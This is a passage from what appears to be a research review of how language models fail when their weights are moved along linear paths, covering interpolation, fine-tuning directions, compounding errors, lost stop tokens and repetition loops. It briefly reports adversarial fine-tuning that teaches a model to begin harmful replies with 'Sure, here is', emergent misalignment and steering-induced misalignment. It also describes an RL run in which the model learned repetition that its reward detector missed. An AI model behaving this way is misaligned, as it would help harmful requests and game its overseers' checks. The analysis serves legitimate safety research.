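Accuracy changes far more gradually. GPQA accuracy makes most of its gain before λ = 0.4, where only 4% of answers contain the marker. Wu and colleagues describe the second stage as the rapid emergence of explicit reasoning, but one of their examples suggests that the reasoning came earlier. The question asks the model to pick one of three phrases. At λ = 0.4, the model writes a full paragraph of deliberation, much like the Thinking model's, but then replaces the closing marker with a special token that normally opens a call to an external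 tool. The model was already reasoning, but Wu and colleagues' measure did not count it because the marker was wrong.

The missing closing marker could also explain the dip on IFEval, which Wu and colleagues attribute to questions that limit the length of the answer. Without the marker, the software may be unable to separate the reasoning from the answer, and may count a page of reasoning as the reply to a request for one phrase. This would fit the score's recovery from 68.8% to 85.9% just as nearly all responses come to include the marker. At λ = 0.5, the model also obeys 93.0% of the prompts in at least one of eight attempts, so it can usually follow the instructions but does so inconsistently.

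The transition depends on more than one part of the network. At λ = 0.8, mixing only the early, middle or late third of the layers, and leaving the rest as in the Instruct model, produced the marker in 0%, 11% and 31% of AIME answers, respectively. Mixing the middle and late thirds together produced it in 100%, far more than the sum of their separate effects. This would be consistent with a threshold, where each third raises the marker's score somewhat, but the model produces the marker reliably only when both are mixed.

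Larger models don't clearly have a sharper transition. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, the transition comes later and varies by benchmark. At λ = 0.6, the marker appears in 48% of AIME answers, 74% of IFEval answers and 90% of GPQA answers. The interpolated width ranges from 0.09 on GPQA to 0.21 on IFEval, compared with about 0.16 on all three benchmarks for the smaller model. Wu and colleagues call the change a "phase transition", but a true phase transition should get narrower as models grow, which these two models don't show.

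They also followed the line from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a reasoning model with the same architecture and again found three stages, the middle one running from λ = 0.4 to 0.8.

### Fine-tuning directions at the same length

Each of these studies uses the length of its own direction as the unit of distance. Chen and colleagues instead rescale every direction to a common length. They test three fine-tuning directions, all starting from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B.

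The first direction, called benign, comes from the official long-context version of the model, whose training data are assumed to resemble the original data. Along this line, the scores plateau and then collapse, much as they do under random noise. The second direction comes from ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose data differ more from the original. The plateau is narrower here, and the scores drop more abruptly at its edge. The third comes from ten steps of adversarial fine-tuning on AdvBench, which teach the model to begin its replies to harmful requests with "Sure, here is". Safety collapses quickly in this direction, while the math, coding and knowledge scores hold up about as well as under random noise.

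The adversarial direction therefore damages one behavior and does almost no harm to the others, whereas the worst-case direction destroys all of them at once.

The fine-tuned models lie at very different points on this common scale. Fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the weights by a length of only 0.071. Reaching length 251, that of random noise with σ = 0.003, means multiplying its task vector by about 3,500, compared with 80 for Alpaca and 1.7 for the long-context model. Chen and colleagues' curves compare directions well, but for Alpaca and AdvBench they therefore mostly describe models that are nothing like the ones fine-tuning produced.

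The long-context direction leads to a working model at α ≈ 0.0018, so a plateau up to about that point is expected. The other two lines reach their fine-tuned models at much smaller α, and nothing guarantees that models beyond those points will work.

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays within 251 of the original model, and they take this as support for the claim that benign fine-tuning inside the basin preserves abilities. But one model they measured, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned by DeepSeek, lies 359 away from the original. The AdvBench run moved the least of all, but in a direction where safety is fragile, so a distance that is safe for random noise is not safe for every kind of training.

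A further experiment compared two directions, one from the loss gradients on code with hidden security flaws and one from those on secure code. Other researchers had found that models fine-tuned on such flawed code can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. The safety plateau is much narrower along the insecure direction than along the secure one, while the knowledge plateaus are similarly wide. This fits a model that becomes harmful but remains capable. The link to emergent misalignment is indirect, though, because AdvBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it volunteers harmful advice.

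### Which curves are cliffs

The table below compares these directions. The onset is the coefficient at which a score has lost 10% of its starting value, and the widths are linearly interpolated between the published points. For Gemma, the coefficient is λ and the starting value is the score at λ = 1. For Qwen3, the coefficient is the fraction of the way back from the Thinking model to the Instruct model. Chen and colleagues' entries describe plotted curves relative to random noise.

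| Direction | Measure | Onset | Width | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, past instruction tuning, Gemma-3-12B | MATH | 1.25 | 0.51 | Borderline cliff |
| Same | IFEval | 1.26 | More than 0.74 | Gradual |
| Same | MMLU-Pro, above chance | 1.19 | 0.75 | Gradual |
| *Task Vector Descent*, toward a math fine-tune, SmolLM2-1.7B | GSM8K | No sudden change | No sudden change | Gradual |
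| *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, checkpoints 0 and 300 | AIME24 | Beyond the peak at β = 3 | Not stated | Gradual rise and fall |
| Wu and colleagues, Thinking to Instruct, Qwen3-4B | Closing marker, IFEval | 0.43 | 0.16 | Cliff |
| Same | AIME 2025 accuracy | 0.37 | Never falls to 10% | Gradual |
| Same, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Closing marker, IFEval | 0.28 | 0.21 | Cliff, coarsely measured |
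| Chen and colleagues, long-context training, Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | Similar to random noise | Similar to random noise | Cliff |
| Same, Alpaca | Benchmark scores | Earlier | Narrower | Cliff |
| Same, AdvBench | Safety | Much earlier | Rapid collapse | Cliff |

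## How gradual changes in probability become sudden failures in output

Each step along a linear path changes a model's logits a little, but a score based on its written answers can hold steady and then collapse. This happens partly because decoding and scoring turn the logits into an answer that is either right or wrong.

### When the top token changes

Under greedy decoding, the output changes only when the margin between the top token's logit and a rival's reaches zero, as with the toy vocabulary earlier. Under sampling, the rival token appears more often as its probability rises, so the change is gradual.

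*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the top token flips exactly when another token's logit gains more on it than the original margin between them. The paper studies rounding errors, but the condition holds for any change in the logits, including one caused by moving the weights. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave different answers to 59 of 100 math problems when run in two different 16-bit number formats. Where the answers first diverged, the median margin was about 0.00001. At matched positions in answers that stayed the same, it was about 5.9. Rounding errors inside the network were about equally large in both groups, so the small margins explain why some answers diverged.

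*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) supports this with an intervention. Fine-tuning a model to widen its top-two margins cut token flips by 35% on GSM8K but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Most margins start wide. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), another study of rounding errors, reports a median margin of 3.12 over 18,689 positions, with margins of 0.25 or less at 8.1% of them. Margins differ so much that tokens flip at different values of α, so the share of flipped tokens does not have to jump.

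Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this share in 802 altered copies of 19 models. Some copies were compressed, and others had random noise in their weights. Felicio fed each copy and its original the same text and counted the positions where their top tokens differed. For small changes, the share of flips grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change in the logits:

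share of flips ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average shift in the margin)

A shift twice as large can close about twice as many narrow margins. The factor of ½ accounts for only half the shifts going toward the rival. The margins in *Vega-Fafnir* imply a density of about 0.3 per unit, so an average shift of 0.1 would flip about 1.6% of tokens, or 16 in a 1,000-token answer.

So thresholds on single tokens produce a steady rise in flips, not a sudden failure. The estimate also implies that most flips are harmless, because if every flip ruined the answer, almost all long answers would fail after even this small shift.

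### How rare errors add up

Call an error fatal if the answer can't recover from it. Suppose every token has the same chance ε of a fatal error, independently of the others. An answer of T tokens then survives with probability (1 − ε)^T. For T = 1,000:

| Fatal error rate per token, ε | Answers that survive |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 37% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 0% |

Between the second row and the last, nearly all answers go from working to broken, while the average token's chance of being safe only falls from 99.99% to 99%.

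To get a curve along a linear path, we need to know how ε depends on α. A simple assumption is that its logarithm rises in a straight line, log ε = kα − c, so that ε grows by a constant percentage per unit of α. For small ε, the survival probability is then

S(α) ≈ exp(−Tε) = exp(−T·e^(kα−c)).

S falls from 90% to 10% as Tε rises from 0.105 to 2.30. The error rate ε therefore has to grow 22-fold, which takes a distance of ln(22)/k, or about 3.1/k. The drop begins at α* ≈ (c − ln T − 2.25)/k, where S is 90%. Longer answers start to fail at a smaller α, but the width of the drop doesn't depend on their length.

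For example, suppose ε starts at one in a million and grows tenfold per unit of α:

| Answer length in tokens | Onset | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Longer answers fail earlier but no more sharply. In the last row, the fall is wider than the plateau, so the curve hardly counts as a cliff. Under this formula, the plateau is wider than the fall only if fewer than about 0.5% of the original model's answers contain a fatal error.

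No published study seems to have measured ε along a line in weight space. The coding scores that Chen and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough check. Dividing each score by the starting value of 0.88 and taking the negative logarithm gives the number of fatal errors per answer that the formula would need:

| Noise σ | Coding score | Implied fatal errors per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
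| 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.0045 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 | 2.08 |

The noise roughly doubles from top to bottom, while the implied errors rise 36-fold. Exponential growth fits fairly well, with errors doubling for about every 0.0006 increase in σ. Growth as the fourth or fifth power of σ also fits fairly well, and the data are too coarse to tell the two apart. Growth in proportion to σ, the pattern Felicio found for flips, doesn't fit at all. If errors grew that way, the noise would have to increase 22-fold for the score to fall from 90% to 10% of its starting value, but here the score falls that far with less than a twofold increase.

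Fatal errors must therefore grow much faster than flips in general. One possible reason is that the tokens an answer depends on tend to have wide margins. Suppose an answer has 100 such tokens, each with a margin of 3, and that noise shifts each margin by a random amount from a normal distribution:

| Standard deviation of the shift | Chance that one of these tokens flips | Answers with all 100 intact |
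|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00003% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.003% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 87% |
| 1.2 | 0.62% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 10% |

If the standard deviation grows in proportion to α, the result is a cliff, with a plateau nearly twice as long as the fall, even though nothing inside the model changes abruptly. At first, almost no shifts are large enough to cross a margin of 3. Then, over a short distance, enough of them cross it to make the output fail. Real margins vary, which would make the fall more gradual.

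*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the related argument that a small share of key tokens carries most of the risk in long outputs, while grammar and context constrain the rest. If so, the relevant T is the number of key tokens, which can be far smaller than the length of the answer.

### Errors that cause more errors

The formula assumes independent errors, but a model's earlier mistakes become part of its input. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns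 for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Part of the decline came from the length of the conversation, since accuracy also fell when the history was entirely correct. Very large models mostly overcame the effect of length, but not of earlier errors. Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every previous answer was wrong.

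*LongProc* (2025), a benchmark for long outputs, gives similar evidence. If the error rate were constant, the logarithm of accuracy would fall in a straight line as outputs get longer. The researchers extrapolated this line from shorter outputs, and most models did worse than it predicted. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting extra text harmed a counter that the model had to write down and read back at every step far more than it harmed local processing. This suggests that long tasks are fragile where each step depends on a value carried over from the last.

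These experiments used unmodified models, so their relevance to cliffs in weight space is an inference. The feedback between errors affects the formula only when an earlier slip, harmless in itself, makes a fatal error more likely. Once a fatal error has ruined an answer, later errors can't lower its score.

If each slip raises the risk of a fatal error at later tokens, the expected number of fatal errors gains a second term, proportional to the slip rate times the fatal error rate. If both rates grow as e^(kα), their product grows as e^(2kα). Where this term dominates, the width falls from 3.1/k to about 1.5/k. The term also grows as the square of the answer length T, so longer answers could then fail more sharply as well as earlier. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical bound on survival that likewise has an extra term in the exponent for drift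 from earlier errors.

Other kinds of dependence make the fall more gradual. Felicio found that flips cluster even when both models read the same text. For a given average error rate, clustering concentrates the errors in fewer answers and leaves more answers intact. Models can also correct some errors that could otherwise ruin an answer.

### Scores from fixed text and from written answers

The basin that Chen and colleagues describe appears when they score answers the model writes, but not when they measure the likelihood it assigns to given answers. The likelihood test records probabilities instead of the top choice, so its result doesn't jump when a different token becomes the most likely. It also supplies the text of the answer, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Their comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

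Felicio's flip counts are an intermediate case, because they keep the threshold but supply the text instead of having the model generate it. They rise gradually, which suggests that thresholds on single tokens are not enough to cause a sudden failure. But the models and tasks were different, and an average over all tokens could miss a sudden change in the few that matter.

The number of flips is also a poor guide to accuracy. In one comparison, Felicio removed weights from Gemma-3-4B with two methods that produced nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

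A plateau can also hide changes in individual answers. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 math problems in two number formats, it solved 27 in one and 28 in the other, but it solved 9 problems only in the first format and 10 only in the second. Gains and losses could cancel out in the same way along a linear path. This can't explain the plateau in Chen and colleagues' safety score, though, since a perfect score leaves no room for gains.

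### The debate over emergent abilities

A similar dispute arose over emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with probability of about p^L, though they acknowledged that digits aren't really independent. A steady rise in p then looks like a sudden gain on long sums. This is the same compounding formula as before, with model size in place of α.

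"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether all-or-nothing metrics can make gradual improvement look sudden, using arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger, but counting the wrong tokens in the same answers showed smooth improvement. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had appeared to score zero sometimes got the answer right. In a collection of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% depended on one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

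Later work found jumps that this doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Performance began to rise once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, where jumps remain after a change of metric. It also criticizes the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps because it can miss an obvious one. For example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the formula's cutoff.

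*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for breaks in several continuous measures during training, such as word length and vocabulary. The breaks occurred at the same time, which the paper takes as evidence of a real reorganization.

The metric argument shows that a sudden change in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model. The replies show that some changes remain abrupt under a smoother metric. Neither side studied lines in weight space, so researchers have to check separately for each cliff whether the model itself changes suddenly.

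A program that no longer runs is useless even if the model's probabilities changed gradually. A smooth metric is still useful in practice because it may give some warning before the program fails.

Even the loss can accelerate. For the small GPT-2 model that Chen and colleagues trained, these are the increases in loss under weight noise:

| Noise σ | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
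| 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 3.03 |

The curve is smooth, but tripling the noise from 0.01 to 0.03 makes the increase 38 times as large. Scoring can't cause this, so some of the steepness must come from the network's nonlinear response.

### Different words, same answer

Chen and colleagues argue that basins are more than a threshold effect, because the noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B refused the hacking request in varying words. If a basin were simply the region where no top token changes, the copies would have written identical text. The researchers call this consistent refusal in different words semantic stability, and suggest that it comes from training, which tends to settle in flat regions of the loss.

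This rules out the simplest threshold explanation, but not one in which most flips are harmless and only a few tokens decide the outcome. The original refusal and noisy versions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 all begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with". Their wording diverges only after that, when the response is already a refusal. A wide margin on those first tokens would preserve the refusal while later tokens varied.

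A small change can also be enough to alter a model's wording. When Du and colleagues changed only the number format, 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to HumanEval stayed the same token for token. Yet for 97.6% of the problems, the two versions' programs either both worked or both failed. Where two tokens are nearly tied in probability, a small change can switch which one the model picks and lead to a different but equally good answer.

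It is unclear why so many different routes lead to the right answer. The reason could well be a robust internal representation of the task, as Chen and colleagues suggest. But their example is a single prompt, and they didn't measure the margins of the tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

### Measurements that could settle the question

A better experiment would record several things at each value of α, on the same prompts:

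| Measurement | If decoding and scoring cause the cliff | If the model changes abruptly inside |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two margins on fixed text | Drift steadily through the onset | Change sharply near the onset |
| Probability of the correct answer's tokens | Falls smoothly | Bends at the same α as the score |
| Partial credit, such as correct steps | Declines more gradually than the full score | Drops about as sharply |
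| Onset for short and long answers | Earlier for long answers | Similar for both |

The experiment should record margins separately for the tokens that decide the answer, since an average over all positions would mostly reflect positions where a change is harmless. It should also save every answer, with the positions of the first changed token and, if possible, the first fatal error. These records would give a direct estimate of ε. If the compounding formula then predicts the measured scores, there is no need to assume a sudden internal change.

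Having the original and modified models continue each other's partial answers would isolate the effect of the modified model's own mistakes. If the modified model does well when continuing the original's text but fails when continuing its own, feedback from earlier errors is a large part of the problem. If it fails on both, the new weights are enough to cause the failure.

Number format and batch size (the number of prompts processed together) can also change greedy answers through rounding, so they should stay fixed along the path. Felicio found exact ties between the top two tokens at up to 6.2% of positions with 16-bit logits, and recomputed the final layer in 32-bit precision before analyzing margins.

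*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that claims of emergence are stronger if they hold across metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and if there is evidence of a mechanism. For a cliff in weight space, such evidence would be a change in the model's activations at the same α as the drop in its score.

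## Why answers stop ending, special tokens leak and text begins to repeat

A model can give a complete and correct answer and still fail because it keeps writing. It can also print a special token in the middle of its answer, or repeat one line until the software cuts it off. In each case the model picks the wrong token at some position, as with any other error. But these failures also affect one another. For example, a model that keeps repeating a line may never reach a point where it could pick the stop token.

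### How a steady fall in one logit produces endless answers

After a finished answer, the stop token competes with every way of carrying on, such as another check of the result or a closing remark. If it loses, the model gets further chances to stop at later positions. Suppose the chance of stopping is h at each of these positions. The share of answers still running N tokens later is then (1 − h)^N:

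| Chance of stopping, h | Limit of 256 tokens | Limit of 2,048 tokens | Limit of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 0.001 | 77% | 13% | About 0% |
| 0.0001 | 97% | 81% | 4% |

Lowering a token's logit by 2.3 divides its probability by about ten if that probability is already small. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the share of cut-off answers rises from 10% to 90% as h, the chance of stopping at each token, falls from about 0.0011 to 0.00005, which takes a fall of 3.1 in the stop token's logit. But if the stop token starts with a probability of 99%, its logit can fall by 11.4 before a tenth of the answers reach the limit. If the logit falls steadily with α, the plateau before answers start being cut off is therefore nearly four times as long as the drop that follows. This produces a cliff without any abrupt change inside the model, as the compounding of token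 errors does.

Average answer length is an earlier warning sign. At h = 0.01, almost no answer reaches the 2,048-token limit, but the average answer is already about 100 tokens long. The table also shows that the onset depends on the limit, so two studies of the same model with different limits could place the onset at different values of α.

The formula doesn't apply directly to greedy decoding. There, how suddenly the share of cut-off answers rises depends on how much the stop token's margin varies between prompts.

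### Scaled-up weights: better answers, fewer endings

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting*, measured cut-off answers at three points on a linear path. The model, Ouro-1.4B, is a looped transformer, which runs each token through the same 24 layers several times. It was trained with four loops. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that processes each position separately, and weights called gains that scale the block's output. They multiplied all these gains by 1.05 or 1.1. In the terms used here, δ equals the gains and is zero for all other weights, and α is 0.05 or 0.1.

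These are the results on GSM8K with four loops, greedy decoding and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The last column counts the words "wait" and "hmm".

| α | Answers cut off | Accuracy of finished answers | Accuracy of all answers | Hesitation words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 4.2% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 86.1% | 78.0% | 4.2 |

Even with every cut-off answer counted as wrong, accuracy over all answers rises from 71.6% to 75.2%. The rise in accuracy among finished answers therefore can't come only from the limit removing the hardest problems.

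The cut-off share rises more than eightfold. In the formula above, halving the chance of stopping would be enough to cause that rise. The formula assumes sampling, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that the stop token's probability may not have to fall far.

On 300 practice problems, Fan and colleagues followed the same line further:

| α | Accuracy with four loops | Accuracy with eight loops |
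|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 66.0% |
| 0.15 | 81.7% | 64.3% |
| 0.2 | 76.3% | 54.0% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 11.7% |

With four loops, accuracy peaks and then declines gradually. With eight, accuracy is still at 90% of its starting value at α = 0.2 but loses most of that by α = 0.3. Eight loops apply the same weight change to each token twice as many times as four, which may explain the steeper fall.

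Two further edits show that whether an answer ends depends on both the stop token and the tokens competing with it. Each token has its own row in the model's output matrix, and multiplying that row by 0.8 multiplies the token's logit by 0.8. Fan and colleagues had an AI agent inspect the model and propose such edits. Shrinking the rows for five spellings of "wait" and "Hmm" at α = 0.1 lowered the share of answers cut off from 12.7% to 5.1%, while the accuracy of finished answers fell only to 83.8%. On the practice problems, shrinking the stop tokens' rows instead led to more cut-off answers.

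The length limit can cut off an answer that the model would have ended on its own. On the harder problems of MATH-500, it cut off 57% of the original model's answers, many of which may only have needed more room. A scoring rule can also hide a failure to stop. On GSM8K, the grader takes the last number in the output, so a model that repeats the right answer until the limit still gets the point. Judging from the figures for α = 0.1, about a fifth of the cut-off answers counted as correct.

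### Lost endings after training and merging

Training can make a model unable to stop without harming its other abilities. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) report that their model's score on the reasoning benchmark BBH fell by 46.82% to 25.14 during further pre-training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept generating text, in many cases producing a special token that marks the start of a new web document. This happened because a setting excluded the stop token from the training loss. When they trained on the same data with the stop token included in the loss, the score reached 66.44, higher than before the further pre-training.

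Excluding the stop token from the usual training loss does so much harm because of how that loss changes logits. At each position, training raises the logit of the correct token and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability. With the stop token excluded, training never raises its logit but still lowers it at all the remaining positions. A task vector from such a run should therefore weaken the model's ability to stop more than its ability to reason, although Li and colleagues didn't test intermediate or larger coefficients.

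Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, came closest to tracking several failures along one line. They averaged the last 40 checkpoints of OpenEuroLLM-Prelude, a model with 9 billion parameters, using two different sets of weightings. One of the merged models worked and the other mostly failed. They then tested points on the line between the two on GSM8K:

| Fraction of the way to the failing model | Answers with the final-answer marker | Answers with repeated text | Median length in characters |
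|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 4.7% | 298 |
| 0.25 | 79.1% | 14.8% | 374 |
| 0.5 | 34.3% | 60.0% | 840 |
| 1 | 13.7% | 82.8% | 1,027 |

Between 0.25 and 0.5, the share of answers with the marker falls by 45 percentage points, and the share with repeated text rises by the same amount. Most of the answers that lose the marker are probably the ones that start repeating. In one of them, the failing model copies a sentence from the problem 28 times until it reaches the 256-token limit, and never does the calculation. Accuracy falls from 38% to 18% over the same range.

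This isn't a cliff by the definition used here, because the marker share has lost 13% of its starting value by the first step and never falls to a tenth of that value. The marker is also ordinary text, so the table doesn't cover special tokens. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that all merges of this kind fail so badly, and the same two methods caused much milder problems in a second model.

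Merging separately fine-tuned models can cause similar failures. *LED-Merging* (2025) describes a merge of three Llama-3-8B models, fine-tuned for chat, math and code, that repeated a phrase about "2 weeks" regardless of the question. In another case, a merged model found the right answer and then repeated it many times.

Some models fail to stop even with unmodified weights. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models that never ended their reasoning on a sizable share of prompts, so the evaluators forced them to stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a Qwen3.5 answer that kept announcing its final reply and never ended. Researchers sweeping along a linear path therefore also have to count such answers at α = 0.

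### Why special tokens might leak

Instruction tuning teaches a model the chat template by showing it conversations with the markers in place. But developers often compute the loss only on the assistant's part of the conversation. The model then practices ending its own turn but never practices opening the user's turn, even though it reads that marker constantly. Special tokens therefore get very different amounts of training as outputs:

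| Token | Where training raises its logit |
|---|---|
| Marker that ends the assistant's turn | At the end of each answer |
| Marker that ends a document | Between documents in pre-training |
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Nowhere, if the loss covers only the assistant's text |
| Reserved token that no text uses | Nowhere |

Ordinary vocabulary can have the same problem. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset, so it can contain tokens that the model hardly ever sees in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these under-trained tokens and presents automatic ways to find them. When they appear in a model's input, they can lead to made-up or garbled output. A moved model that leaks one of these tokens then reads it as input, so a single leak could spoil the rest of the answer.

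Training pushes down the logit of a never-correct token only on the kinds of internal states that occur in training, and the push nearly disappears once the token's probability is tiny. Nothing ensures that the logit stays low on other states. Moving the weights produces unfamiliar states, in which such a token might happen to get the highest logit. Training also pushes all never-correct tokens in the same direction, so a shift in the opposite direction could raise many of their logits together. This explanation is a hypothesis, and no published study seems to have tracked the logits of special tokens along a line in weight space.

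Another possible explanation is that the model correctly predicts that a marker comes next but picks the wrong one. This fits both the Qwen3-4B answer described earlier, in which a tool-call marker appeared where the reasoning should have closed, and the model in Li and colleagues' experiment, which began a new document where it should have stopped. The position of a leak could help distinguish the two explanations. A wrong choice of marker should occur where some marker belongs, whereas a marker that outscores the other tokens by accident could appear mid-sentence.

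Activation steering provides some examples of leaked tokens at high strength. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, added a steering vector to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at five strengths. Another model scored the coherence of 313 answers from 0 to 100, and an answer passed if it scored above 50. The published numbers for three of the strengths are:

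| Steering strength | Mean coherence | Answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.05 | 313 |
| 3 | 26.43 | 63 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 4 |

For one prompt, the output at strength 3 begins with the word "model" in angle brackets, four times in a row. This looks like a formatting symbol but may be ordinary text to the model. At strength 5, the output begins with a line-break tag, followed by the end-of-text token and the token that ends a chat turn. Here the model produced the ending tokens far too early, so leaked special tokens don't always come with answers that run on.

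Cao and colleagues state that their results don't establish a phase transition. These strengths are also too far apart to show how suddenly coherence falls. Because they steered activations rather than weights, moving the same model along a path in weight space could cause different leaks.

### How a loop keeps itself going

A loop sustains itself because each repetition is added to the model's input. According to earlier work summarized in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), the probability of repeating a sequence rises with each repetition. *LoopGuard* (2026) also describes loops as self-reinforcing and hard to escape once the model assigns high probability to the repeated text.

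A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has some chance of leaving the loop after the first copy of a line, and this chance halves with each further copy:

| Chance of leaving after the first copy | Loops that never end |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 81% |

If the model's chance of leaving a loop stayed constant, even at 0.1, every loop would eventually end. When that chance keeps shrinking, a loop usually ends within a few copies or not at all. A moderate change in how the model first responds to a repeated line can therefore determine whether the model recovers.

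Asked how many ways there are to choose 5 students from 6, for example, Fan and colleagues' looped model answers correctly with four loops. With eight loops, it gets as far as 6!/5! and then writes "= 6! / 5!" more than two hundred times, copying the last expression instead of doing the one remaining division.

Researchers haven't settled why models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) distinguishes two proposed causes, repetition in the training text and circuits inside the network that copy earlier text. Experiments support a causal role for the training text, but they involve few models and don't rule out that the network's size and architecture also contribute.

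Looping had become less severe as instruction-tuning data improved and models grew, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). It returned with reasoning models, whose training text contains a lot of backtracking and rechecking. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) compared 50 looping and 50 normal answers from such models. Shortly before a loop began, attention shifted toward words where the next step was highly uncertain, often in reflective phrases. This resembles the hesitation that keeps Fan and colleagues' model from finishing, although that team didn't measure attention in this way.

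Uncertainty could also explain why moving the weights starts loops. *Repetitions are not all alike* cites evidence that models tend to repeat text when their predictions of what comes next are uncertain. If a change in the weights damages knowledge and reasoning before it damages copying, the model's predictions would become less certain while it could still repeat what it had just written. Researchers could test this by measuring how well the model continues a repeated random sequence at each α. If the explanation is right, copying should still work when the benchmark score begins to fall.

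### A training run that collapsed in five steps

A model can start repeating itself after a very small change in its weights. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding individual reasoning steps and correct final answers. Up to step 360, none of the answers that the checking program accepted as correct were cut off or highly repetitive. At step 361, some of the accepted answers were cut off and some were highly repetitive. By step 365, accuracy and rewards had dropped sharply.

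At the learning rate of 0.000001, five steps with the usual Adam-type optimizer would move each weight by at most about 0.000005. Across 7 billion weights, the total change would have a length of at most about 0.42, compared with 251 for the random noise that Chen and colleagues' version of this model largely withstood.

This path isn't a straight line, and the collapse is sudden partly because of feedback that a straight path doesn't have. Some repetitive answers counted as correct and earned a reward, so the next update made repetition more likely. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their detector missed. Like the worst-case directions, the collapse shows that a short move in weight space can make a model fail, but it is weak evidence of how suddenly the same model would fail along a fixed direction.

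### Is there a fixed order?

The evidence doesn't point to a consistent order in which these failures appear. When Fan and colleagues scaled up the gains, more answers reached the length limit while accuracy was still improving. In Wang and colleagues' merged models, missing endings, repetition and wrong answers increased together. Cheng and colleagues also saw cut-off and repetitive answers appear at the same step.

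These failures can also occur in different orders within a single answer. The model that Li and colleagues studied first gave the right answer and then failed to stop. The failing merged model began repeating itself before it had worked anything out, so it never reached an answer. At six loops, the scaled-up looped model found the right answer to a question about potatoes and then wrote "So the answer is 95 minutes." 125 times. Its failure to stop after answering allowed the repetition to start, and the repetition then kept it from stopping.

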